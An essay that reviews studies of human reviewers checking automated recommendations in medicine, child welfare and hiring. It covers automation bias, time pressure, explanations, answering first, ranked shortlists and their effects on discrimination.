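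Reviewers may also not use the extra time they are given. In the first of the alien experiments, people who had worked with the timer kept working quickly after the researchers removed it. If clinicians behave the same way, staff who have hurried for years may keep confirming drafts in three minutes even after their hospital shortens its lists.

People may also use the time to defend what they already believe. Rosbach and colleagues measured the distance between the expert's final estimate and the AI's in cases where both had erred in the same direction. For each point between the expert's first estimate and the AI's, this final distance grew by 0.65 points without the countdown and 0.56 with it. The researchers took this as a sign that time pressure weakens confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing view.

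A simpler explanation is that experts give all advice the same weight w, whether or not it fits their view. An expert who starts 20 points from the AI would then end 20(1 − w) points from it, and a fall from 0.65 to 0.56 would follow if w rose from 0.35 to 0.44. The finding may therefore be another measure of hurried experts' heavier reliance on the AI, and it gives little reason to think that more time makes people stubborn.

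Other findings, however, favour giving reviewers more time. According to Swaroop and colleagues, Rastogi and colleagues found that people with more time were less anchored to an AI's recommendation and made predictions more in line with their own knowledge. In the second alien experiment, participants also overrelied less without time pressure when the recommendation came first. The pathologists' unaided estimates were more accurate without the countdown, which matters because reviewers can hardly correct a system without sound judgement of their own.

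The experiments suggest that a little more time brings a modest and unreliable benefit. But they compare short reviews with somewhat longer ones, such as 4.5 seconds with 9. None compares signing a batch of 50 denials with opening a patient's file, a difference large enough to determine whether any review happens at all. The radiologist with 120 scans can fully check every scan only if her list is shorter, though a shorter list doesn't guarantee that she will.

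Time also does little to help a reviewer who has nothing to examine. Two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims they received for denial lacked even basic details such as the patient's race and gender. Without more information, five minutes per claim would have given them hardly any better grounds for disagreeing with the system.

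## Information the reviewer has apart from the recommendation

A reviewer who knows nothing about a case except the recommendation can only accept it or guess. The argument for human review therefore depends on three premises, which are that the reviewer has some evidence or skill that the system lacks, can draw on it when making the decision, and gives it the right weight against the recommendation. If any of these is false, there is little reason to expect the reviewer to decide better than the system.

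Skill alone can give a reviewer information that the recommendation lacks. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) compares several algorithms with radiologists who had only the chest X-ray to go on. The radiologists were no better on average, but among patients for whom every algorithm predicted atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, they correctly cleared a sizable share of those who didn't have it. A reviewer who is no better than the system overall can therefore still be worth consulting about some patients.

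The second premise often fails because of how an employer sets up the work. A moderator who sees a photograph without its context, or a recruiter who sees only the first twenty names, may have the skill to spot a mistake but lack the information to do so.

### How one fact can justify an override

Suppose that software reads head scans and that 5% of its "no bleed" results are wrong. A doctor then reads in a patient's notes, which the software didn't use, that the patient recently fell while taking blood thinners. Suppose this is true of 60% of the patients with wrong results and 6% of those with right ones. Among 1,000 patients with "no bleed" results, 30 of the 50 with wrong results and 57 of the 950 with right ones will have this history. For a patient with this history, the probability that the result is wrong is 30/87, or about 34%.

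Bayes' rule gives the same result without the imaginary patients. The odds after learning a fact are the odds before it multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which here is ten. The odds of an error start at 1 to 19 and become 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or about 34%.

A 5% chance of error is below the override threshold of 0.1 from the earlier example of a missed bleed, but a 34% chance is well above it. Any fact a little more than twice as likely when the software is wrong as when it is right would be enough to reach that threshold. But even the striking fact that raises the chance of error to 34% does not reach the threshold of 0.5 that applied when overriding was a burden to the doctor.

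The ratio of ten applies only if the software has not already used the fact. If it had processed the notes and allowed for the fall, the fall would be much weaker evidence about whether the software was wrong, and a doctor who still multiplied the odds by ten would be counting the same evidence twice.

### Child-welfare workers and a faulty score

In August 2016, Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced a risk score for its child-welfare hotline, where call workers decide whether a report of abuse or neglect needs an investigation. The tool used county records to predict whether a child would be removed from home or reported again, and showed the worker a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal was 18 or higher, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

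The county later discovered that the tool had shown incorrect scores for some families because some database queries had wrongly returned zeros. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

The workers had no way of knowing which scores were wrong, but they often acted as if they did. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, and around 30% of the others. They investigated 66% of all the reports that the tool marked as mandatory, but only 57% of those it had marked by mistake, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to drop one.

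The score seems to have influenced the workers, although workers who ignored it could have produced much the same pattern. After its introduction, the workers investigated 71% of the reports that deserved the mandatory mark, up from 58%, while their overall rate of investigation stayed at about 45%.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think access to information was a key reason the workers succeeded. The workers had heard the call, and they could open the county's records themselves, where the family's history was intact. The tool was supposed to have used much of this information, but the workers got it by a route that the fault didn't affect, so it still gave them an independent check on the tool. They had also learned to read these records before the score existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well.

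This is probably the most encouraging evidence for human review, since the workers were making real decisions about families. An "error" here, though, means a difference from the recalculated score, which is itself only a prediction. Later events give some support to the workers' judgement. Among investigated families with displayed scores between 11 and 15, social workers opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the rest. But nobody knows what an investigation would have found in the families the workers turned away.

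The workers were also much better at correcting scores that were too low than scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. A worrying phone call is a good reason to investigate a family with a low score, but an unremarkable call may be a weaker reason to dismiss a high score, because the caller may not know what the records contain.

### Radiologists and the patient's history

The county's data show what the workers decided, but not how they combined the score with everything else they knew. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied that step with 227 professional radiologists in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper first released in 2023. The radiologists read chest X-rays under four conditions. They saw the image alone, the image with an AI's predictions, the image with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The history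 included the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI had used only the image.

A patient's history can help a radiologist interpret an ambiguous image. A cloudy patch on a lung may be fluid, pus or blood, and a persistent cough makes pus from pneumonia more likely. Without a cough, the radiologist has more reason to suspect cancer.

The researchers measured how far each radiologist's estimated probability of disease was from the joint verdict of five experienced chest specialists. The clinical history reduced this distance by 4%, a small but statistically significant amount. The AI's predictions did not significantly reduce it, even though the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists and they moved their estimates towards its predictions. The history may have helped partly because the five specialists, whose verdict defined accuracy, had read it too.

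The average combines two opposite effects. Confident predictions that a disease was absent helped radiologists, while uncertain ones made their performance worse. The predictions also helped radiologists who had been uncertain, but harmed the performance of those who had been confident that the patient didn't have the disease. Someone who weighed evidence perfectly would not expect to do worse with more of it, because they could ignore whatever was useless, so the radiologists must have been weighing the evidence badly.

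Agarwal and colleagues describe the weighing with a formula:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(odds from the radiologist's own evidence).

The strength of the AI's evidence is how much more likely its prediction is when the disease is present than when it is absent, given what the radiologist already knows. An ideal reader gives this evidence and their own a weight of 1 each. The paper defines automation bias as giving the AI's evidence too much weight relative to one's own. In the model that best fitted the data, radiologists gave it too little, and they treated the AI's prediction as if it were independent of their own reading, although both came from the same image.

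A radiologist can underweight an AI's prediction and still follow it too far. In a made-up case, one patient in five has the disease, so the odds are 1 to 4 before anyone looks at the image. A radiologist studies a faint shadow and puts the probability of disease at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. The AI, responding to the same shadow, predicts 50%, or even odds. If its prediction were new evidence, it would be four times as likely with the disease as without it, and her odds should rise to 4 to 9, or 31%. But the prediction rests only on the shadow she has already considered, so she should stay at 10%. If she treats the prediction as new evidence but gives it half weight (b = 0.5), her odds double to 2 to 9, or 18%.

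This helps reconcile the result with the mammography experiment, in which radiologists often followed wrong suggestions. A reviewer can undervalue a system in general and still defer to it in cases where it adds no useful information.

Given these mistakes, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases are best left to either the radiologist alone or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. This counts against having a person check every recommendation. But they also find that many more patients would benefit from the combination if radiologists weighed the evidence correctly, so training might change this conclusion.

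### A heart-sound system that gets worse

How much weight a reviewer should give a recommendation depends on how reliable the system is, and this can change without warning. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers told them at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but had edited its answers so that it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten.

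The physicians' accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Half of them had to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and the accuracy of these first answers did not fall significantly. The physicians could still classify the sounds, but they gave up correct answers when the AI disagreed. Afterwards, only 12.5% of the 48 physicians mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 37.5% did so when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system.

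In the last block, the AI was wrong every time and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians' 58% accuracy means that they overrode it in 58% of cases. In the three later blocks, they did better than the AI would have done alone but worse than physicians working without it.

The 96% figure helps explain their deference. Suppose a doctor is right 75% of the time alone, and her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. If the AI is 96% accurate, they will disagree in 27 cases out of 100, and the AI will be wrong in only three of those, so she would be sensible to defer. If the AI is always wrong, they will disagree whenever she is right, which is 75 times in 100. In a block of ten cases, she would see seven or eight disagreements when she should have expected two or three. That would strongly suggest a fault, but only if she trusts her own answers enough to blame the AI. The physicians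 who answered first lost confidence in their own judgement sooner than they lost trust in the system.

The final block has several limitations. Each sound came with a visual display, and in that block the researchers deliberately paired each sound with the display from a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had failed. Schlicker and colleagues therefore cannot say how much of the drop came from the wrong recommendations and how much from the mismatch. The mismatch probably wasn't the main cause, because the physicians who answered first saw the same displays and their first answers did not show the same drop. The blocks also came in the same order for everyone, so tiredness may have contributed. Few real systems go from 90% to zero within 40 cases. The physicians also had no patient to examine and almost no other clinical information. On a ward they would have had more grounds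 for disagreeing with the AI, but also more distractions.

### Doctors who saw the results of their decisions

In an experiment reported in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), doctors had evidence that contradicted an AI. Each doctor treated 60 imaginary patients who had an invented disease. The AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. For each patient, the doctor chose whether to give the drug and then immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

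In the first experiment, with 105 doctors, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the second, with 118 doctors, 70% recovered with or without it. At the end, the doctors rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
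| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: rated effectiveness (correct: 50) | 69.5 | 51 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness (correct: 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

A reviewer who follows a recommendation nearly every time rarely finds out what would have happened otherwise. In the first experiment, the doctors gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, so they saw only about three who went without it. They treated about 17 of the "less sensitive" patients and left 13 untreated, which gave them a much better comparison, and their rating for that group was almost exactly right.

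That can't be the whole explanation, because the doctors in the second experiment misjudged evidence that was available to them. They left about 19 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated and could see them recovering just as often, but still rated the drug at 47.

Vinas and colleagues also offer a more charitable reading, that some deference may have been reasonable. Nobody told the doctors how the AI worked or whether anyone had tested it, and they knew nothing else about the disease. Doctors also learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. This argument is stronger for the choice of whom to treat than for the final ratings, which asked only how well the drug had worked.

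### Do explanations help?

One popular remedy is to have the system explain its recommendations. An explanation is part of the system's output, so it is not independent information, but it can help reviewers use the information they have. If the Allegheny tool had displayed its inputs, a worker might have seen a zero where she knew the family had a long history, and realised that the score was wrong. De-Arteaga and colleagues raise this possibility, but also the possibility that a neat summary of the inputs would have discouraged workers from opening the records at all.

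Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021), in *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, tested several kinds of explanation on 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists. Each clinician read short descriptions of patients, some with a recommendation and some without, and chose antidepressants for them. A third of the recommendations were wrong. Some recommendations came with no explanation, and some with a placebo explanation, which was only that the recommendation was based on the patient's diagnosis codes. Others came with a list of four features of the patient's history that had supposedly driven the prediction, or with relevant prescribing rules, such as preferring a sedating drug for someone with insomnia.

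Five experts had rated each drug for each patient. Clinicians scored 1 for a best choice, 0.5 for a fair one and 0 for a poor one. Without a recommendation, their average score was 0.357.

| Explanation | Score with a right recommendation | Score with a wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.394 | 0.298 |
| Placebo | 0.357 | 0.311 |
| Patient features | 0.397 | 0.262 |
| Prescribing rules | 0.390 | 0.327 |

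No kind of explanation made right recommendations significantly more useful. Wrong recommendations brought scores significantly below the unaided level only when they came with the list of patient features. This doesn't prove the list was worse than no explanation, because the differences between the four kinds were not significant. The prescribing rules scored best of the four and were the only kind that gave clinicians something to check the drug against, but their higher score could also be due to chance.

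Reviewers can also score poorly by ignoring good advice. The clinicians who knew most about machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who knew nothing about it, and clinicians who were more familiar with it tended to be less accurate. Knowing how these systems work evidently did not help the clinicians judge when to trust this one.

Other studies of explanations are no more encouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which clinicians were 61.7% accurate with predictions from a biased AI and 63.9% accurate when the predictions came with explanations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025), in *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, showed ten Italian clinicians predictions of whether COVID-19 patients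 needed a hospital bed, each with three types of explanation. Half of the predictions were wrong, and the clinicians knew that some were, but their average compliance was still 86%. They liked the simplest type of explanation best, but an explanation that is easy to follow may not help a reviewer find a mistake. The experiment had only ten clinicians and no cases without explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations made them more compliant.

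### Wrong advice from language models

A language model can give reasons for a wrong diagnosis as fluently as for a right one. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* calls doctors' vulnerability to these plausible errors a "fluency trap". Two randomised trials have tested how doctors cope with such errors, but neither separated the effect of the explanation from that of the diagnosis.

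The first study, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, took place in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary reference sources. One group received recommendations without errors. For the other group, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

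Physicians who received error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases with unaltered advice, the gap on the other three was about 28 points. Consulting the advice was voluntary, and the physicians had other sources available and had learned to be critical of it, but these protections were not enough to keep the errors from lowering their scores.

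However, like the mammography experiment, the trial had no unaided group, so part of the gap may exist because good advice helped the first group on those three cases.

The second trial tested a way to warn physicians about the particular cases in which the advice was wrong. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with serious errors in three. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and a red, amber or green rating of each recommendation, based on the average verdict of three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

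Unlike an explanation, the light is evidence from outside the system about whether this recommendation is wrong. Like the fall in the head-scan example, a red light can push a doctor's suspicion over the threshold if it appears much more often beside wrong advice than right advice. The light is less useful when the other models make the same mistakes as the system. The trial tested the light together with the general accuracy figure, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

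### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

Another remedy is to hide the recommendation until the reviewer has formed their own view. This should prevent anchoring, and it ensures that the reviewer has looked at the case. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this alongside other "cognitive forcing" measures, such as making people wait for the AI's answer or ask for it. These measures reduced overreliance compared with ordinary explanations, but people disliked the ones that worked best. In the experiment with imaginary aliens, people under time pressure also relied less on bad advice if they had to answer before seeing it.

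Experts may become more attached to their first answer. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional view were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a colleague for a second opinion when they disagreed with it. They acted more independently of the AI but were no better at judging when they should.

In the heart-sound experiment, answering first did not help. In the last block, the physicians who had answered first were right in 52% of cases after seeing the AI's recommendation, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. It would be rash to conclude that answering first does harm, because each group had only 24 physicians and the researchers had predicted the opposite result, but answering first did not stop physicians from abandoning correct answers.

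*Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* (Hedman, Kosuta and colleagues, 2025) found the same thing on a larger scale. In Sweden, 259 primary care doctors and medical students diagnosed 21 pictures of eardrums, then diagnosed them again in a different order with advice from a fake AI. The advice was right for 18 pictures and wrong for three. Overall accuracy rose from 64% to 75%, but it fell from 41% to 25% on the three pictures with wrong advice.

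When participants had been right and the AI was wrong, they switched to a wrong answer 54% of the time. Some of this was ordinary inconsistency, since participants also abandoned 9% of their right answers when the AI agreed with them. The three pictures were harder than the rest, so inconsistency there was probably greater, but it is unlikely to account for the whole difference. All participants answered before seeing the AI's answer, so Hedman and colleagues cannot show whether they would have done even worse if they had seen it first.

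The mixed results make sense if reviewers follow wrong advice for different reasons. Answering first helps a reviewer who would not otherwise have examined the case properly. It does little for one who reached the right answer but then deferred to the system because it is 96% accurate. That reviewer needs a reason to doubt the system in this case, such as a fact missing from its input or up-to-date figures on its error rate. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than a busy doctor to notice when a system starts to fail, because they can monitor its results across many patients.

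## Ranked lists and the choices they leave to recruiters

The doctors in these experiments always had a scan, recording or case description to examine, even when they judged it badly. Recruiters often don't open the applications that most need a second look. If a recruiter sees only the top 20 applicants, having more time and being good at spotting transcription errors cannot help the applicant ranked 60th.

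### From an application to a shortlist

A hiring system starts from a description of the job's requirements, which AI may already have shaped. For *Resume-ing Control* (2026), Surati, Bellini and Black interviewed 22 American recruiters in late 2025. One recruiter had Google's Gemini transcribe his conversation with the hiring manager, then used AI to draft the interview questions and scoring guide.

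The system next gives each application a score. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, simulated one way of doing this. A language model turns the job description into a long list of numbers, a, and each résumé into another, b. The score is their cosine similarity,

a·b / (|a| |b|),

which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction and falls as they diverge. The simulated system kept the top 10% of résumés.

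Other systems learn from past results. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) describes the one at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of over 180,000 CVs for people to contact about a vacancy. A model reads the advertisement and a CV together and predicts how well they match. It learned from feedback given by people recruiters had contacted before, so a high score may partly mean that someone would welcome the suggestion, not that they would be good at the job.

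A single score hides the grades for each criterion. Suppose a system grades skills, experience and a recorded interview from 0 to 100, and weights them 50%, 30% and 20%. Ben gets 75 for all three, so his score is 75. Ana gets 90 for skills, 70 for experience and 30 for the interview, so her score is 45 + 21 + 6 = 72. Her interview grade is low because bad audio garbled the transcript. With a grade of 60, she would have scored 78 and ranked above Ben. A recruiter might question the 30 if the system showed all three grades, but the total of 72 gives no sign of a problem.

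The score also doesn't show how uncertain it is. If each score has a standard error of five points, and the errors are independent and normally distributed, the difference between two scores has a standard error of about seven. Ben's three-point lead is then weak evidence that he is the stronger applicant. Without other information, there is about a one-in-three chance that Ana is.

A ranked list hides the size of the gaps between scores, so first and second place look equally far apart whether they differ by 20 points or a fraction of one. For *Does Fair Ranking Improve Minority Outcomes?*, Sühr, Hilgard and Lakkaraju (2020) collected lists from TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs. In one list of ten workers, the scores ranged from 0.8339 to 0.8686, and fourth and fifth place were 0.0004 apart.

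Finally, the system or the recruiter cuts the list off at some rank. If the cutoff falls between Ben at 20th and Ana at 21st, the recruiter reads his application but not hers, even though his lead over her is doubtful.

### Advising and narrowing

An automated score can advise a recruiter about applicants they will look at anyway, or it can narrow the recruiter's options by determining which applicants they look at. If an employer shows all 500 applications in order of arrival with a score beside each, the scores are advice. Sorting the applications by score starts to narrow the options, even if the recruiter can scroll to the bottom. Showing only the first twenty limits the recruiter to those applicants.

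A recruiter can override advice by disagreeing with an opinion about a person they already know about, but to override a narrowed list they have to search for someone who was left out, without any sign that there is anyone to find. That search adds to the burden k in the override formula. The recruiter's suspicion p that any particular person was wrongly left out also stays low, because they know nothing about that person.

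Suppose 500 people apply for a job, 50 of them are suitable, and the system shows the recruiter 20 applicants, including 12 of the suitable ones. The list wrongly includes 8 people and leaves out 38 suitable ones, a total of 46 errors. Even a recruiter who judges everyone on the list perfectly can correct only the 8 wrong inclusions, or 17% of the errors, because the recruiter doesn't see the 38 suitable applicants who were left out.

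Her work raises the share of suitable people on the list from 60% to 100%, and a manager who interviews only those 12 might conclude that the process works very well. But the share of suitable applicants who get through is still 12 out of 50, or 24%.

Of the 38 suitable applicants left off the list, 30 would have missed out even with a perfect ranking, because the list has only 20 places. Mistakes in the order excluded the other 8. An employer with one vacancy may not mind, since the list still includes 12 suitable candidates. The exclusions mainly harm the applicants who missed out, and they harm the employer only if the best person was among them.

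### How far down recruiters look

Kaya and Bogers analysed Jobindex's logs for 58,765 jobs from April 2023 to July 2025. For each job, the system offered a list of 100 people, and the recruiter could use the list, search the database by hand, or both. On average, recruiters saw 106 CVs per job, at least as short summaries, opened 24 and contacted 23. Jobindex had told them to contact between 15 and 25. It had also set the list at 100 because earlier logs showed that recruiters looked at about that many CVs, so a recruiter could easily stop at the end of the list.

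Recruiters ignored the ranked list altogether in 37% of jobs, and in the rest they could search further after checking it. Kaya and Bogers compared the results by gender, dividing the selection rate for women in the database by the rate for men. A ratio of 1 means equal rates, and 0.8 means that a woman was 80% as likely to be chosen as a man.

| People chosen | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
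| Top of the system's list, with no human involved | 0.699 |
| Contacted by recruiters who ignored the list | 0.813 |
| Contacted from the list | 0.791 |
| Contacted through a search after checking the list | 0.876 |

The recruiters' choices were more balanced than the system's, and most balanced when they looked beyond its list. Differences between jobs can't explain the gap between the last two rows, which come from the same jobs, but they could explain why recruiters who had checked the list searched in a more balanced way than those who ignored it. Recruiters chose when to use the list, and the system's top choices were slightly more balanced in the jobs where they used it (0.710). Jobindex hides names and photographs from recruiters. It also doesn't know who was eventually hired, so the logs can't show whether the wider search found better people.

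In the interviews by Surati and colleagues, recruiters seemed less inclined to look beyond the software's choices. One called the match percentage that ChatGPT gave her "a helpful tip". Another, whose AI tool did the initial screening, felt no need to double-check the people it had filtered out. A third said she could "almost blindly" advance the 15% of applicants that an AI agent had approved. She still felt in control because she was responsible and the agent did only what she told it to do.

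She may well have set the agent's criteria carefully, but she would have to open some of the rejected applications to find out how it applied them to a particular applicant. Readers can't judge from the interviews how common her approach is, because the researchers sought out people who already used generative AI and most of the 560 they contacted did not take part.

Several recruiters also treated a perfect match as a warning sign, because applicants now use AI to rewrite their résumés around the job description. This suspicion is a check on the top of the list, but it doesn't help applicants ranked lower.

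### The pull of the first position

People favour the top of a list even when they can see all of it. Collins, Tkaczyk and colleagues (2018), in *A Study of Position Bias in Digital Library Recommender Systems*, shuffled some of the reading recommendations that two services gave their users. The top position drew 53% more clicks on one service and 87% more on the other than it would have if position made no difference. People may be more careful when they choose an employee, because very little is at stake in clicking on a paper.

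Sühr and colleagues tested hiring more directly. They asked 1,079 online participants to act as employers and, for each of three jobs, choose and rank four people from a list of ten. One screen showed all ten candidates' completed tasks, positive reviews and reliability. Seven were men and three were women, and most of the women were in the bottom half of TaskRabbit's ranking. Some participants saw that ranking, some saw a random order, and others saw a "fair" ranking that moved women up to make the top places more proportional.

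| Share of first choices that went to women | TaskRabbit's order | Random order | Fair order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving assistance | 10.3% | 22.0% | 27.7% |
| Event staffing | 15.6% | 22.3% | 28.7% |
| Shopping | 20.7% | 24.5% | 27.8% |

The candidates were the same in every column, so the order alone changed who was chosen first. In the researchers' statistical model, rank influenced the first choice more than the number of completed tasks did, but less than reliability did. The effect shrank when participants could choose more people. Across all four choices for moving assistance, women made up 23.3% of the people chosen with TaskRabbit's order and 28.5% with the fair order.

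Participants had some reason to follow the ranking, because the researchers had told them that an algorithm had analysed each candidate's full résumé, which participants could not see. But the ranking didn't show them when one candidate's lead over another was too small to deserve any weight, as a lead of 0.0004 was.

The fair order worked best when the women's records were similar to the men's, raising the women's share of the four choices for moving assistance by about ten percentage points. On a list where the men had completed many more tasks, it raised the women's share by only two points, perhaps because participants reasonably preferred experience.

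Employers' own preferences also mattered. In another version, the researchers swapped the candidates' genders but kept every profile and position the same. With TaskRabbit's order, the three candidates of the minority gender received 17.3% of first choices for moving assistance when they were men and 10.3% when they were women. A better order can bring people to an employer's attention, but the employer may still pass them over. Some participants deliberately chose from the bottom of the list to give inexperienced people a chance.

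### Biased advice when every candidate is visible

If recruiters reliably corrected biased advice about the candidates they saw, employers could fix much of the problem by showing them more candidates. Wilson and colleagues tested whether people correct such advice, using 528 online participants who were not professional recruiters. In each round, participants had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Four candidates were about equally qualified, two of them white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth was plainly unqualified, to check that participants were paying attention.

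Participants chose three candidates per round, first without AI and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or completely biased. For high-status jobs such as construction manager, they chose mostly white candidates in 49% of rounds without AI. This rose to 90% when the AI recommended only white candidates, and fell to 9% when it recommended only candidates who were not white. With moderate bias, participants favoured each group about as often as the AI did.

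Anyone who chose three of the four qualified people had to take two from one group and one from the other, so favouring one group in 90% of rounds raises its share of interviews from about 50% to 63%. That is less extreme than the 90% figure sounds, but an employer who hired this way would still be discriminating on a large scale.

It is also hard to say which recommendations a participant should have overridden, because the four qualified candidates were nearly tied and following the AI never meant choosing a clearly worse person. The bias was visible only across many rounds, and each participant completed just four. Even participants who rated the recommendations as poor were influenced by some of them. A recruiter who handles one vacancy at a time may be no better able to notice the bias, but an employer could find it by comparing hundreds of shortlists.

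Professionals in a European experiment followed advice much less closely. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose between two applicants 12 times, either for a job or for a loan. The applicants were real people who had already done an arithmetic task or played a game that tested whether they repaid money. Participants earned more if they chose someone who had done well.

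One group worked without AI advice. A second had advice from a "generic" AI that used gender and nationality among its inputs and strongly favoured men. A third had advice from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which AI they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

Participants followed the fair and generic AIs about equally, and neither very closely. Even when the AI graded the first applicant two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by always following either AI. The advice still changed the overall results. Participants without AI slightly favoured women, those with the fair AI favoured neither sex, and those with the generic AI favoured men. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

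So a warning about discrimination did not make people more selective about which advice they used. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's summary of the research, concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. In follow-up interviews, the 13 participants tended to put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on whether their decisions had turned out well.

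Differences between the two experiments could explain why one group followed the advice so much more closely. Wilson's participants chose between near-equals in a hurry, so a recommendation was a convenient way to break a tie. Gaudeul's participants had just stated their own preferences about applicants, and those preferences influenced their choices about as much with AI as without it. Participants in both experiments could see every candidate, but the bias in the advice still affected their decisions.

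### The employer's reply

An employer can fairly answer that somebody has to narrow the list. At five minutes each, reading 500 applications carefully would take almost 42 hours, while reading a shortlist of 20 would take 100 minutes. Recruiters told Surati and colleagues that AI had added to the excess of applications by helping people apply for jobs they had no chance of getting, and one complained of salespeople applying to be content editors.

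Without software, the recruiter would probably skim. *Eye-Tracking Study* (2018), by the job-search site Ladders, put the average first look at a résumé at 7.4 seconds. At that speed, a recruiter could look at all 500 résumés in about an hour, but would miss suitable people too. Wilson's participants had nearly a minute per résumé and still chose the plainly unqualified candidate in 15% of rounds, although online participants may take less care than someone hiring a future colleague.

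Recruiters can also be prejudiced when they skim résumés. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2004 experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which résumés with typically white names received 50% more calls from employers than those with typically Black names. A ranking that repeats some of this bias could still be better than the people it replaces.

The recruiter could instead read carefully in order of arrival and stop once she has enough good candidates. With 50 suitable people among 500, she would need to read about 120 applications to find 12, which would take ten hours. About 38 of the 380 applicants she left unread would be suitable. The ranked shortlist missed the same number but took a sixth of the work.

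This comparison favours the software, but it treats all exclusions as equal. Someone who applies late for one job may apply early for the next, whereas someone whom a widely used system underrates may miss the shortlist at one employer after another for the same reason. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, 2025) gives an example of how this could happen. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who had used the same language model as the screening system were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified people who had written their own résumés. A recruiter who saw only the shortlist would see well-written applications and have no reason to suspect a problem.

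### Designs that show recruiters more

Showing the criteria separately would help with errors like Ana's, because a recruiter who sees a 30 beside a 90 and a 70 has reason to look again. The system would also have to show candidates below the cut who have unusual combinations of grades, or the recruiter would never see her. There is little evidence that showing separate grades improves decisions. Gaudeul and colleagues displayed a grade for every characteristic, including gender and nationality, and the generic AI still shifted choices towards men. They did not test a version without the separate grades, so the display may have reduced that shift or made no difference.

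Score bands replace exact ranks with groups, such as 70 to 79, and list candidates in random order within each group, so that a trivial lead doesn't look like a real one. Sühr's random order more than doubled women's share of first choices for moving assistance. This supports bands only indirectly, because it shuffled all ten candidates, whereas bands would keep the larger differences in score. The width of the bands also matters, since ten-point bands would put Ana and Ben together, while five-point bands starting at 70 and 75 would separate them again. If the last band on the shortlist contains 60 people and the recruiter has time for ten, the employer could draw lots, which would at least give Ana a chance.

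A recruiter can look for suitable applicants the system excluded by reading a random sample from below the cut. In the earlier example, 38 of the 480 hidden applicants are suitable, so a random sample of 20 would contain between one and two of them on average, and about one sample in five would contain none. She would double her reading to find very few people. The sample is much more useful as a check on the system. Over ten similar vacancies, she would read 200 hidden applications and find about 16 suitable people, enough to estimate that roughly 8% of applicants below the cut are suitable, which the employer has no direct way of knowing without such a sample.

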